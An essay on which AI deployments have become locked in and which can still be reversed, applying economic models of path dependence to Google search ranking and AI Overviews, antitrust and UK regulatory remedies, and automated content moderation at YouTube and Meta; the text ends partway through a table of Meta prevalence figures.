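# Which uses of AI have become locked in and which can still be reversed

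## What counts as lock-in and what counts as reversal

Lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use although people know of a better alternative, because switching would take more money or effort than decision-makers will accept. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s by studying typewriters and railways. It now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments have given AI work that people or simpler software used to do, such as ordering search results, removing abusive posts, scoring loan applicants, writing code and answering the phone. Some of these deployments (a deployment is one AI system doing one task) became established so fast that nobody in charge seriously discusses removing them. Others lasted a few months before the old staff came back. The difference matters to anyone who wants to add a safety measure, since a change that takes a week's work in the first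 month may later take the work of a whole department.

Lock-in is a form of path dependence, the broader idea that earlier choices influence which later choices are affordable. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, uses railway track as its example. Over half of the world's routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the first modern railways. Engineers have mostly preferred a broader width, but the trains run well enough, and path dependence alone is not a problem. Spain's track is an example of lock-in. It is wider than that of neighbouring countries, and the mismatch has cost more as trade with the rest of Europe has grown, but an estimated bill of 5 billion dollars kept Spain from converting.

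Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes AI lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, money already spent, organisational routines, governance arrangements and accident. A deployment stays in place because of its reversal cost, which is everything an organisation must spend to change course. One part is the switching cost, the expense of moving to another product or supplier, which includes exporting the data, rewriting the connections to other software and retraining staff. Another part, often the larger, is the cost of rebuilding a fallback. A fallback is the earlier way of doing the task, kept in working order with its staff, skills and procedures. A restaurant that takes bookings through an AI phone line has a fallback if it still has a paper bookings book and a waiter who knows how to keep it. If it has lost both, it would have to rebuild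 the fallback to return to taking bookings by hand.

Reversal comes in three kinds.

- Restriction is the mildest. The AI stays but may do less, or people may opt out of it. Someone whose email program drafts replies turns the drafting off for letters to family and leaves it on for work.
- Replacement exchanges one AI model or supplier for another. A shop that translates its website with one machine-translation service moves to a rival, and a machine still does the translating.
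- Withdrawal gives the task back to people or to a simpler method. A school that had software mark its essays returns them to the teachers.

These kinds of reversal are listed from weakest to strongest, but a stronger one is not necessarily harder, and a firm that finds one kind easy may not find another easy. A firm may change AI suppliers every year without trouble and still be unable to do the task without AI, so it helps to ask exactly what a deployment has locked people into.

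### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known account of how lock-in arises is a small model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. He set it out in an IIASA working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and published a revised, much-cited version in *The Economic Journal* in 1989.

In this model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in an unknown order, and each must choose a technology on arrival and keep it. Half of them, the R types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S types, prefer B. Each technology benefits its user more the more people have already adopted it, for instance because makers improve it with experience or because having more users makes it more useful.

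With the numbers Puffert reproduces from the 1989 article, an S type gets 8 from A and 10 from B when nobody has adopted either, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to what it pays. So an S type compares

8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) with 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B)

and goes against his own taste once A is more than 20 adopters ahead. The R types mirror him. As long as the lead stays within 20 either way, everybody follows his own liking, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on a fair coin. Sooner or later it passes 20 on one side. From then on both types choose the leader, each choice lengthens the lead, and the race is over. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical restatement, this threshold appears as an absorbing barrier, a point of no return.

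In the gambler's ruin calculation, A and B have even chances when they start level, and one of them takes the whole market after 441 adopters on average. If A happens to get ten adopters ahead, its chance of taking the whole market rises to 74 per cent, purely because of the order in which adopters arrived.

Arthur identified four properties of markets where returns rise with adoption: the outcome may be inefficient, an observer cannot predict it from tastes and costs, small early events decide it, and modest policy cannot change it afterwards. For example, when A leads by 25, a subsidy of a little over 0.5 to each new buyer of B wins back the S types, but when A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 8, almost as much as B was worth to them at the start. If returns fall with adoption instead, as with hydroelectric power once builders have used up the good dam sites, the effects of early events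 average out and the two technologies end up sharing the market.

In this first version neither technology is better for everyone, but in Arthur's second table one is. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and 19 to one who follows 90 others, while technology B is worth 4 at first but 31 after 90 adoptions. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, so nobody adopts B, and late adopters are much worse off than they could have been if earlier adopters had chosen B.

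Arthur's model assumes that buyers never reconsider, which limits what it can explain about AI. Lock-in in his sense concerns what the next buyer chooses and involves no switching cost. Many AI services bill by the month, and their customers can leave. If they stay anyway, the cause is something the model leaves out.

A variant from 2026 comes closer. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, starts from Arthur's payoff and lets the quality of the work change as more people delegate to AI. The payoff to a user when *n* people have adopted is

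U(*n*) = P(*n*) / C + *r* × *n*

where P is the quality of the result, C the effort it takes, and *r* the gain from doing as others do. Hila's formula has quality falling with every adopter. The accompanying argument is milder: quality may rise at first and then fall past some threshold, when unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to judge what the AI gives them.

Suppose effort (C) is 1, *r* is 0.1, and quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 with each adopter. After 100 adopters quality has halved to 5, but the payoff has risen from 10 to 15, so each person is right to join even as the work gets worse. In general, the payoff keeps rising as long as *r* is larger than the loss of quality per adopter divided by C. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in, where people who would rather check the AI's work give up checking because those who don't check produce more. It has the form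 of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by delegating whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone checked.

Hila offers a theory without data, and its conclusions depend heavily on *r*. This may be large for a freelance translator whose rivals all deliver in an hour, but it is close to zero for someone planning a holiday with a chatbot, who will stop using it if quality falls. Hila also thinks the state may be unstable, since errors can accumulate until buyers no longer trust anybody's product, and expects a stubborn minority of checkers or strict institutional rules to prevent the state from arising in some places.

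Two further models place the problem in the individual user. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people whose starting skill and reliance on AI fall on opposite sides of a boundary diverge permanently, and a person who delegates can do better at first but eventually do worse than if they had never delegated. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), eroding skill can produce two stable states, one of them near-universal use of AI. Surprisingly, more varied AI output can make that state harder to leave, presumably because original work without AI is more rewarding when everyone's AI-assisted work looks alike.

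### When a decider reverses

All this explains how a deployment gets entrenched. Whether somebody will undo it is a simpler sum. Let the decider be whoever has the power to reverse, usually a firm or a public office. It reverses when

(yearly harm it bears − yearly benefit it gets) × years it looks ahead > reversal cost

A hypothetical call centre has replaced most of its telephone agents with an AI voice system. The system saves 2 million a year in wages but does harm worth 3 million a year through wrong answers, refunds and lost customers. The managers look two years ahead, so reversing is worth (3 − 2) × 2 = 2 million to them.

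In the first months, the former agents are still in the building and their manuals are up to date, so going back would cost 0.8, and the firm does it. If the firm hesitates instead, the trained staff find other jobs, and hiring and training a new team would cost 4. The same managers, with the same information, then keep a system that loses them 1 every year. That is reasonable if they look two years ahead, but managers who planned five years ahead would still pay to go back. If the cost rises evenly from 0.8 to 4 over two years, it passes 2 after nine months. Those nine months are the window, the period in which someone will still bear the cost of reversing the deployment or adding a measure to it.

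Suppose customers bear two thirds of the harm, in hours on hold and bills that are never corrected. The firm's own share is then 1 a year against a benefit of 2, so the left side of the condition is negative and the firm will never reverse on its own, even if reversal is free. This is not strictly lock-in, because the cost of changing isn't what stops the firm. The two look the same from outside, and people often propose the remedy for one when the problem is the other. Making reversal cheaper won't change the firm's decision while it benefits more than it is harmed. Courts, regulators or customers who can leave would have to make it bear more of the harm. With a reversal cost of 0.8, the firm would have to bear more than 2.4 of the 3 before it acted.

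The sum treats harm and benefit as constant and certain, and it leaves out discounting of the future and a firm's concern for its reputation. But those who decide can still be different from those who bear the consequences. British railways went on hauling tiny, badly braked coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimates that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and brought society a return of about 24 per cent a year. But the change was not profitable for the railways, because collieries and others owned many of the wagons, the rules obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay compensation, and the savings would only have come once most of the old stock was gone. After the state nationalised both railways and mines, the small wagons disappeared. Another historian, Van Vleck,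 had defended them as a sensible way to deliver coal in small lots, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from that.

### The keyboard dispute

The reversal condition assumes that the alternative is better, but perhaps people mostly stay with what they have because it is better. Economists have argued at length about whether this is true of the typewriter keyboard, and each side in an argument about an entrenched AI system tends to repeat one side of that dispute.

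The economic historian David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why nearly all keyboards begin with the letters QWERTY. Christopher Sholes had arrived at that layout by trial and error, partly to keep the type bars of his typewriter from jamming, and better mechanisms soon made the precaution unnecessary. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps only 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Then teachers of the new method of touch typing taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines for which they could find typists, and typists learned the layout that offices used. Rival makers switched to QWERTY because changing a machine's keys cost less than retraining typists, and by the mid-1890s it was the standard. David added that August Dvorak's 1932 layout was far superior, citing Navy experiments in the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within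 ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They tracked down the Navy report and described it in *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their case for the magazine Reason. The report compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 given extra practice on QWERTY. For the QWERTY group alone, it averaged the first four tests to get a starting speed, which by itself cut the group's measured improvement almost in half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment, according to a later investigator, Earle Strong. Strong did a more careful study for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who got the same further training on QWERTY.

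That rules out the ten days, and what else it rules out depends on how we define lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reserve the word for cases where a better option exists, people know of it, and switching is not expensive. They call such cases remediable and doubt, with good reason, that anybody has found one in a market. In Arthur's second table, an owner of technology B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later, and buyers who expected many others to adopt B would choose it from the start. AI suppliers own their products and can set such prices, so the objection applies more strongly to competition between two AI models than to competition between keyboard layouts that no one controls.

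On the definition here, by contrast, a high cost of changing is what makes a case lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no problem in the call centre with a reversal cost of 4, because the firm has made the best of its situation. Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. Puffert, who sides largely with David, grants that retraining typists would not have paid. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with typing teachers' part in QWERTY's rise, and cites an ergonomist's estimate that the layout is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. QWERTY probably owes its place to history, and it seems a little less efficient than the alternatives but not worth replacing.

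Three kinds of evidence help separate a locked-in deployment from one that people simply prefer. The first is what newcomers choose, since a new firm has no old system to protect, though it may still need to be compatible with everyone else. The second is what people do when switching costs fall. Computers made it very easy to change a keyboard's layout, but few people did, and Liebowitz and Margolis count that in QWERTY's favour. However, typists still had to relearn the keys, so only part of the switching cost had gone. Forced interruptions are better evidence. If an outage or a ban makes people do without a tool for some weeks and they stay away once it returns, they had been locked in. If they rush back, they probably liked it.

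The best test is a trial like Strong's, with equal training on both sides. That condition is easy to get wrong with AI. If a hospital compares its AI system with what remains of the old team after three years without practice, it is measuring how hard it would be to go back, and may mistake that for the quality of the AI. The fair comparison is with a fallback that has been properly maintained, such as a team that has kept in practice.

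### The Collingridge dilemma

Such evidence tends to come late, a problem at the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so entangled with everything around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Puffert notes that Paul David made a similar point about path dependence a few years later: lock-in can happen before anyone knows how well the different paths would have turned out.

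The call centre shows how the two halves work together. Suppose that in the first months the managers bear all the harm but do not know whether it is 3 a year or nothing. Going back costs 0.8 and the system saves 2 a year, so with a two-year outlook they should go back only if they are more than 80 per cent sure of the bad case. Hardly anyone is that sure about a new system after three months, so they reasonably wait. By the time they learn that the harm is 3 a year, going back costs 4 and is worth only 2 over two years. The condition for reversal never holds, although it would have held easily if they had known the harm when going back cost 0.8. Introducing a system in stages or keeping a fallback in working order is an attempt to learn the harm while the cost of going back is still low.

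The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions on both sides. People sometimes know the harm from the start because an older system did the same thing. And the cost of control does not always rise. Changing the keys became cheaper for typewriter makers over the same years that retraining typists became more expensive. Puffert also mentions farmers who all sprayed because their neighbours did, since drifting pesticide kills the insects that would otherwise eat the pests. No single farmer could leave this arrangement, but in some places it broke down when the pests grew resistant.

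## Search ranking: learning from users and default placement

Three parts of Google's search business are locked in to very different degrees. Software that learns from users ranks the results, contracts make Google the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and since 2024 an AI-written answer has often appeared above the links. Google could turn off the AI-written answers tomorrow. The contracts continue in a weaker form even though a court found them illegal. The learned ranking would be hard to reverse because Google has no real earlier system left to return to.

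### How ranking came to depend on clicks

A search engine stores copies of web pages in an index and, when somebody types a query, picks pages from the index and ranks them. Google's early ranking formulas counted things like matching words and links from other sites, and engineers adjusted the formulas by hand. Clicks then gave Google a second source of information. If most people who look up a dishwasher's error code skip the first result, open the third and don't return to the results, the third is probably the better answer.

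The best public account of how Google uses clicks comes from United States v. Google, the antitrust case over its search business, especially the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Navboost, one of Google's core ranking systems, stores what people clicked after each query in what a Google engineer described in court as a giant table. A larger log called Glue does the same for everything else on the results page, including maps and images, and records how long people hover over a result.

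A table doesn't help with a query that nobody has typed before. RankBrain, which Google introduced in 2015, turns words into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases that have similar meanings. This lets Google treat an unfamiliar query like a familiar one. BERT, a language model that Google added to search in 2019, takes account of word order and small words, so it can distinguish a search for trains from York to Leeds from one for trains going the other way. RankEmbed, a later system, can find relevant pages that lack some of the query's words. Google trained it on search logs and the scores that human raters gave to results.

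These systems form a loop. People search, Google records what they click, the records improve the results, and better results bring people back. The same records help Google decide which pages to copy and how often to refresh them. The loop matters most for rare searches, as an invented example shows. Suppose an engine needs 50 clicks on a phrase before it can order the results reliably, and people across the country type that phrase 60 times a year. An engine with 90 per cent of all searches, about Google's share in the United States, gets enough clicks within a year. One with 6 per cent, about the share of Microsoft's Bing, gets three or four clicks a year and needs 14 years. If people type the phrase a million times a year, both engines have more clicks than they can use.

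Google's advantage lies in rare phrases, which make up about a third of its searches. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the US antitrust case against Google, cited an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing in one week. Of these, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing. Navboost, which Google uses to rank results, draws on 13 months of clicks, and Bing would need about 17 and a half years to collect as many.

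Some evidence suggests that this loop is weakening. RankEmbed trained on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and still gave better results. Google considered using click data in the basic training of Gemini, its family of large language models, and decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. The judge also found no proof that Google's clicks made its AI answers better than those of its competitors. But RankEmbed did learn from clicks, and it helped most with rare phrases, so a rival starting with few clicks would still be behind, though probably less far behind than it would have been ten years ago.

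### Paying to be the default

A rival with equally good results would still have had trouble reaching people. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled in August that Google had broken antitrust law through contracts that gave browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of its advertising revenue for making it the default search engine. Google paid them more than 26 billion dollars in 2021, about 18 cents of every dollar it earned from search advertising and nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined. The partners also agreed not to preinstall any other general search engine. About half of all American queries reached Google through these deals, which gave it more clicks to learn from.

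Google's lead reinforced itself, as in Arthur's model, and Google could also spend the revenue from earlier users on acquiring new ones.

Two competitors show how this affected alternatives to Google. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users in 1998, the year Google started. By 2009 it had stopped crawling the web and producing its own results, and Bing supplied them instead. To leave Microsoft, Yahoo would have to find another supplier or rebuild a search engine from nothing. Neeva, a subscription search engine that a former Google search executive founded in 2017, began by licensing Bing's results and by 2022 answered about 60 per cent of queries with its own systems. It closed in May 2023. Microsoft has spent nearly 100 billion dollars on search over two decades.

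None of this proves that users are locked in. They may simply prefer Google, which the same ruling called the highest-quality search engine in the industry. Since 2020 European regulators have required Android phones to show a choice screen that asks the user to pick a search engine. One study estimated that this reduced Google's share by between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. The small drop suggests that people prefer Google, though most who saw the screen had never used another search engine long enough to compare.

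In a field experiment reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to use Bing for two weeks. About a third then chose to stay with Bing. So most people went back to Google by choice, but a large minority had stayed with Google out of habit or a wrong idea of Bing. Market-share figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

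### What the court ordered and refused

The government and the states asked for a long list of measures. Mehta's decisions of September 2025 on the main ones were these.

| Measure | Ordered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| End to exclusive deals for search, the Chrome browser and Google's AI assistants | Yes | Such deals were the violation |
| Sharing the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed with rivals | Yes | Google gained this data partly through the illegal deals |
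| Sharing the data that trains Gemini | No | No proof that it gives Google an advantage |
| Sale of Chrome | No | Google did not use Chrome to carry out the violation |
| Ban on paying for default placement | No, for now | Harm to phone makers, browsers and consumers |
| Choice screens | No | Courts should not design products, and the screens had changed little in Europe |
| Letting publishers limit Google's use of their pages | No | No connection with the violation |

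Mehta's refusal to ban payments matters most for whether the lock-in can be reversed. He accepted that a ban could open the market, but he expected many partners to keep Google as the default anyway because their customers want it. Google would then keep the traffic and save tens of billions of dollars. Partners who switched to a weaker engine would earn less. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that it might go out of business. Samsung warned that its phones could become more expensive or lose features.

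Default placement in search is a clear case of lock-in. Google's payments for it had kept the market from changing, and so many firms had come to depend on the money that a judge thought banning the payments would be too expensive, even though he found the case for a ban sound. He also hoped that AI companies, which were raising huge sums, might soon outbid Google for defaults. He is prepared to reconsider a ban if competition doesn't recover.

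The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on 5 December 2025, limits any deal that pays for default placement to one year. Google must give qualified competitors click data at least twice, at marginal cost and with privacy safeguards, along with a list of the pages in its index. It must also supply them with search results for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use these results for at most 40 per cent of its American queries, and the limit then falls. This cap should stop competitors from ending up like Yahoo, since they can use Google's results only while they build their own search engines.

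Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but overturn the ruling that lets Google keep paying for default placement (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, July 2026). The states argue that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google asked the court in October to throw out the verdict (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google have jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The case remains unsettled more than six years after the government filed its complaint in October 2020.

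### AI Overviews

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. For some queries, a version of Gemini writes a short summary of the search results, with links, that appears above the ordinary results. Within days people were sharing absurd summaries. One recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, advice that came from an old joke on Reddit. Another suggested eating a small rock every day, an idea from a satirical article.

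On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced more than a dozen changes. Google would show fewer summaries for nonsensical questions, rely less on satire and on advice from users' posts, and set stricter conditions for health questions. Restricting the summaries took about two weeks. It was easy because the ordinary search results were already directly under the summary and because one company could decide alone.

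The retreat was brief, and by October 2024 Google offered the summaries in more than 100 countries. In July 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, said they had over 2 billion monthly users. Reid testified in the remedies hearing that American searches had risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent since the launch, and that she expected a growing share of queries to bring up a summary. Google has since added AI Mode, which lets people ask longer questions and explore a subject in more depth.

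The effect looks different for the websites whose pages feed the summaries, which seem to get fewer clicks. The American polling organisation Pew Research Center analysed about 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing. About 18 per cent of the searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

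Pew observed what people did rather than running an experiment. Summaries appear more often for long queries and for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not have clicked on anything even without a summary. The real loss in clicks is therefore probably smaller than the gap Pew found. Google says that a page linked in a summary gets more clicks than it would have as an ordinary result for the same query. Both can be true, because the few pages that the summary links to may gain clicks while websites as a whole lose them.

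The reversal condition explains why Google restricted its AI summaries in 2024 but has not withdrawn them. Absurd answers embarrassed Google itself, so it had a reason to limit them. Newspapers and other websites lose money when the summaries reduce their visits, while Google gets more searches and more satisfied users. These incentives give Google no reason to withdraw the feature, even if doing so would be easy.

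### The British rules

The United Kingdom has tried to give publishers some say in whether Google uses their content in AI search features. In October 2025 its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on the company without first proving that it broke the law. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to give publishers effective tools to keep their content out of these features, a requirement it called a world first. Under the order, a newspaper should be able to refuse AI Overviews and still appear in the ordinary results. Google had previously offered the two as a package.

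The order also requires Google to explain in plain terms how its AI uses publishers' content (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). According to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*, Google must also name and visibly link its sources, supply figures on how people engage with publishers' material in AI features, and let publishers refuse to have their content used to train or fine-tune its models. A second requirement, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It obliges Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and it applies to the AI features too. This should make it harder for Google to push down a website that has opted out.

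Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to implement the publisher order. It told the CMA that controls for individual pages were feasible but would take the whole period, according to the trade site PPC Land's article *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. It expected to launch parts of a broader control in June. Google had already announced in March that it was working on such controls, so the CMA concluded that the order would probably not be very burdensome.

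Leaving may be harder for publishers. If one newspaper opts out and ten competitors stay, readers still get an answer from a summary of the competitors' articles, and the newspaper loses its link. Publishers may be like the farmers who could not stop spraying on their own, in that each does better by staying but all would do better by leaving together. Large publishers have more power because they may be able to get paid by threatening to leave. The CMA has told a parliamentary committee that it will watch whether publishers get a fair exchange and may take further measures, including work on payment for content.

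The CMA has gone further on defaults than the American court was willing to. In September the CMA (2026) proposed that Google ask people to choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and prompt them again every year. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could be among the options if they meet technical and security conditions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that the screen would have 12 places, that users could not skip it in Chrome on desktop computers and iPhones, and that there would be a trial period of at least a week.

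The test-drive is the most promising part. European choice screens asked people to judge engines they had never used, and the two-week trial with Bing suggests that some would change their minds after using one. It is uncertain whether a week is long enough, and people who choose Google at the first screen may never try anything else. The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA published the replies on 26 October on its page *Google's general search services* (2026). Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that officials were still working through them in early November. The CMA expects to decide by the end of the year.

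### What is left to go back to

Of all these parts, AI Overviews are the easiest to withdraw, because the list of links is still there. But the list is useful only as long as people keep publishing pages to link to, and it will get worse if lost visits drive enough websites out of business. Users' habits are changing too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that people now ask longer and more complex questions, for which a list of links is less useful than a summary.

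A user can also easily change the default on their own phone, and under the American judgment Google's partners can now reconsider every year. But they still depend on Google's payments, and leaving would cost them just as much, so Apple or Mozilla could renew year after year for the reasons that persuaded the judge not to ban the payments.

Learned ranking has no comparable alternative to return to. People once found websites through directories that editors compiled by hand, but Yahoo closed its directory at the end of 2014 and DMOZ, the large volunteer-run one, closed in 2017. An engineer could still write an older kind of formula that counts words and links, but Google's engine also uses clicks to decide what to copy and keep in its index, so removing clicks would mean rebuilding much more than the ranking step. The results would be worst for rare phrases, where people most need help.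 Users who switch from Google to Bing still get a ranking learned from clicks.

Neither regulators nor the companies have proposed withdrawal, which leaves restriction and replacement. The British fair ranking rule is a restriction, since software still orders the results but Google must be able to defend its criteria. The American data order tries to make replacement possible by letting competitors learn from the clicks that Google collected.

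## Content moderation: volume beyond human reviewers

Content moderation is deciding which posts a platform removes, hides or leaves up. Unlike search ranking, it still has an earlier method to return to. People can read a post and judge whether it breaks the rules, and the largest platforms pay thousands of them to do so. But they cannot review every post, so the use of software to screen posts is locked in. Platforms have changed other parts of the system quickly and more than once, including the confidence score required for the software to remove a post and which rules it enforces before anyone complains.

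### From upload to appeal

Software first compares each upload with databases of known material. Once reviewers have confirmed that a video shows child abuse, for example, the platform stores its fingerprint, a string of numbers calculated from the images or the sound. The software then blocks later copies, even slightly cropped ones. Matching makes few mistakes but finds only copies of material that people have already judged.

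Platforms screen new material with classifiers, programs that have learned from many labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. The platform sets a threshold above which the software removes a post by itself, and a lower one above which the post joins a queue for human reviewers, along with posts that users report. According to YouTube's help pages, its software removes spam and re-uploads of videos that reviewers have already rejected, and a reviewer assesses whatever else it flags. People whose posts are removed can usually appeal, and the reviewers' decisions become training examples for the next classifier.

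An invented example shows what reviewers contribute. A platform receives 10,000 posts. Its classifier scores 100 of them above 0.95, and 95 of those break the rules. It scores another 400 between 0.7 and 0.95, and 200 of those break the rules. If the software removes the top 100 and reviewers who make no mistakes check the other 400, the platform removes 300 posts, 5 of them wrongly. Without reviewers, it can either leave the 400 up and miss 200 bad posts, or lower the threshold to 0.7 and remove all 500, 205 of them wrongly. An engineer can change the threshold in minutes, but no setting matches the result with reviewers.

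### How many reviewers full review would take

People produce "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). (Meta owns both platforms.) Take 200 billion, the lowest figure the phrase allows, and suppose that a reviewer spends ten seconds on each item:

- 10 seconds per item = 2,880 items in an eight-hour day
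- 2,880 × 65 working days = 187,200 items per reviewer per quarter
- 200 billion ÷ 187,200 = about 1.07 million reviewers

Ten seconds may be enough to review a comment, but not a video. At 30 seconds per item, Meta would need 3.2 million reviewers, not counting managers, holiday cover or second reviews. YouTube's moderation team had about 10,000 people in 2020. At an assumed 15,000 dollars a year per reviewer, Meta would pay 16 billion dollars a year at ten seconds per item and 48 billion at 30 seconds. Full human review is physically possible, but it costs far more than any platform will pay.

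Confirming removals is a much smaller job than finding bad posts. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, not counting large spam attacks, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). If it removed five million a day and each took a minute to review, about 14,600 full-time reviewers could check every removal before it took effect. The team would have to be larger than that, because it would also read flagged posts that turned out to be harmless, but a big company could pay for it. The volume of posts is therefore why software has to do the searching, but letting it also make the final decision is mostly a matter of money and speed.

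### The 2020 experiment

In March 2020, during the pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and for a few months gave its software more freedom to remove videos without them, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). YouTube could either limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, or let the software remove more videos and accept more mistakes. It chose the second, deciding to "cast a wider net", in the company's words quoted in The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

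| YouTube videos | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals by uploaders | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Reinstated | 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The figures for removals come from Tubefilter (2020), those for first-quarter appeals from The Independent, those for other appeals and reinstatements from a Hungarian government website (2020), and the success rates from Search Engine Journal.

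Uploaders appealed against just under 3 per cent of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled in the second. Only about 1.4 per cent of the videos removed in the second quarter were restored. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, since most people never appeal, but appeals are not a reliable basis for estimating how much higher, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Comment removals rose too. YouTube removed 2.1 billion comments in the second quarter, three times as many as in the first, and software found 99.6 per cent of them, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020).

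The jump in removals reflects a policy decision as much as the quality of the software, because YouTube lowered its standard of proof at the same time as it lost reviewers. Lockdown probably also changed what people uploaded. The decision had some merit, since the software often acted before anyone could see the videos. About 42 per cent of those removed had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

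In September Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said that the company was bringing more reviewers back. This restricted the software's role without ending it. The software kept searching for and removing videos, but people again made more of the decisions that it had made badly. Claire Wardle, a co-founder of First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, told the Financial Times that software had become good at spotting violence and pornography but could not cope with a rambling three-hour video about a conspiracy, which even people find hard to judge. The reversal took about six months and was cheap because YouTube still had its review team.

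### Meta removes less

Unlike YouTube, Meta chose in January 2025 to rely less on automated moderation. Its software would still look for illegal and severe material such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, but for lesser violations Meta would rely more on user reports. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were wrong.

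Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, and its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta said its mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent.

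These figures appear to count mistakes, so they would fall along with removals even if the software had become no more accurate. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test. Meta first published it worldwide for the third quarter of 2025, at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. About one removal in ten was wrong, at the better end of the range Meta had estimated before the change. By mid-2026 precision was around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision does not measure how many bad posts the software misses.

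For those, Meta publishes prevalence, the estimated share of views that are of content that breaks its rules. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly after the change, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more.

| Facebook, violent and graphic content | Share of views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
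| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was removing less by mistake |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which altered how they label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

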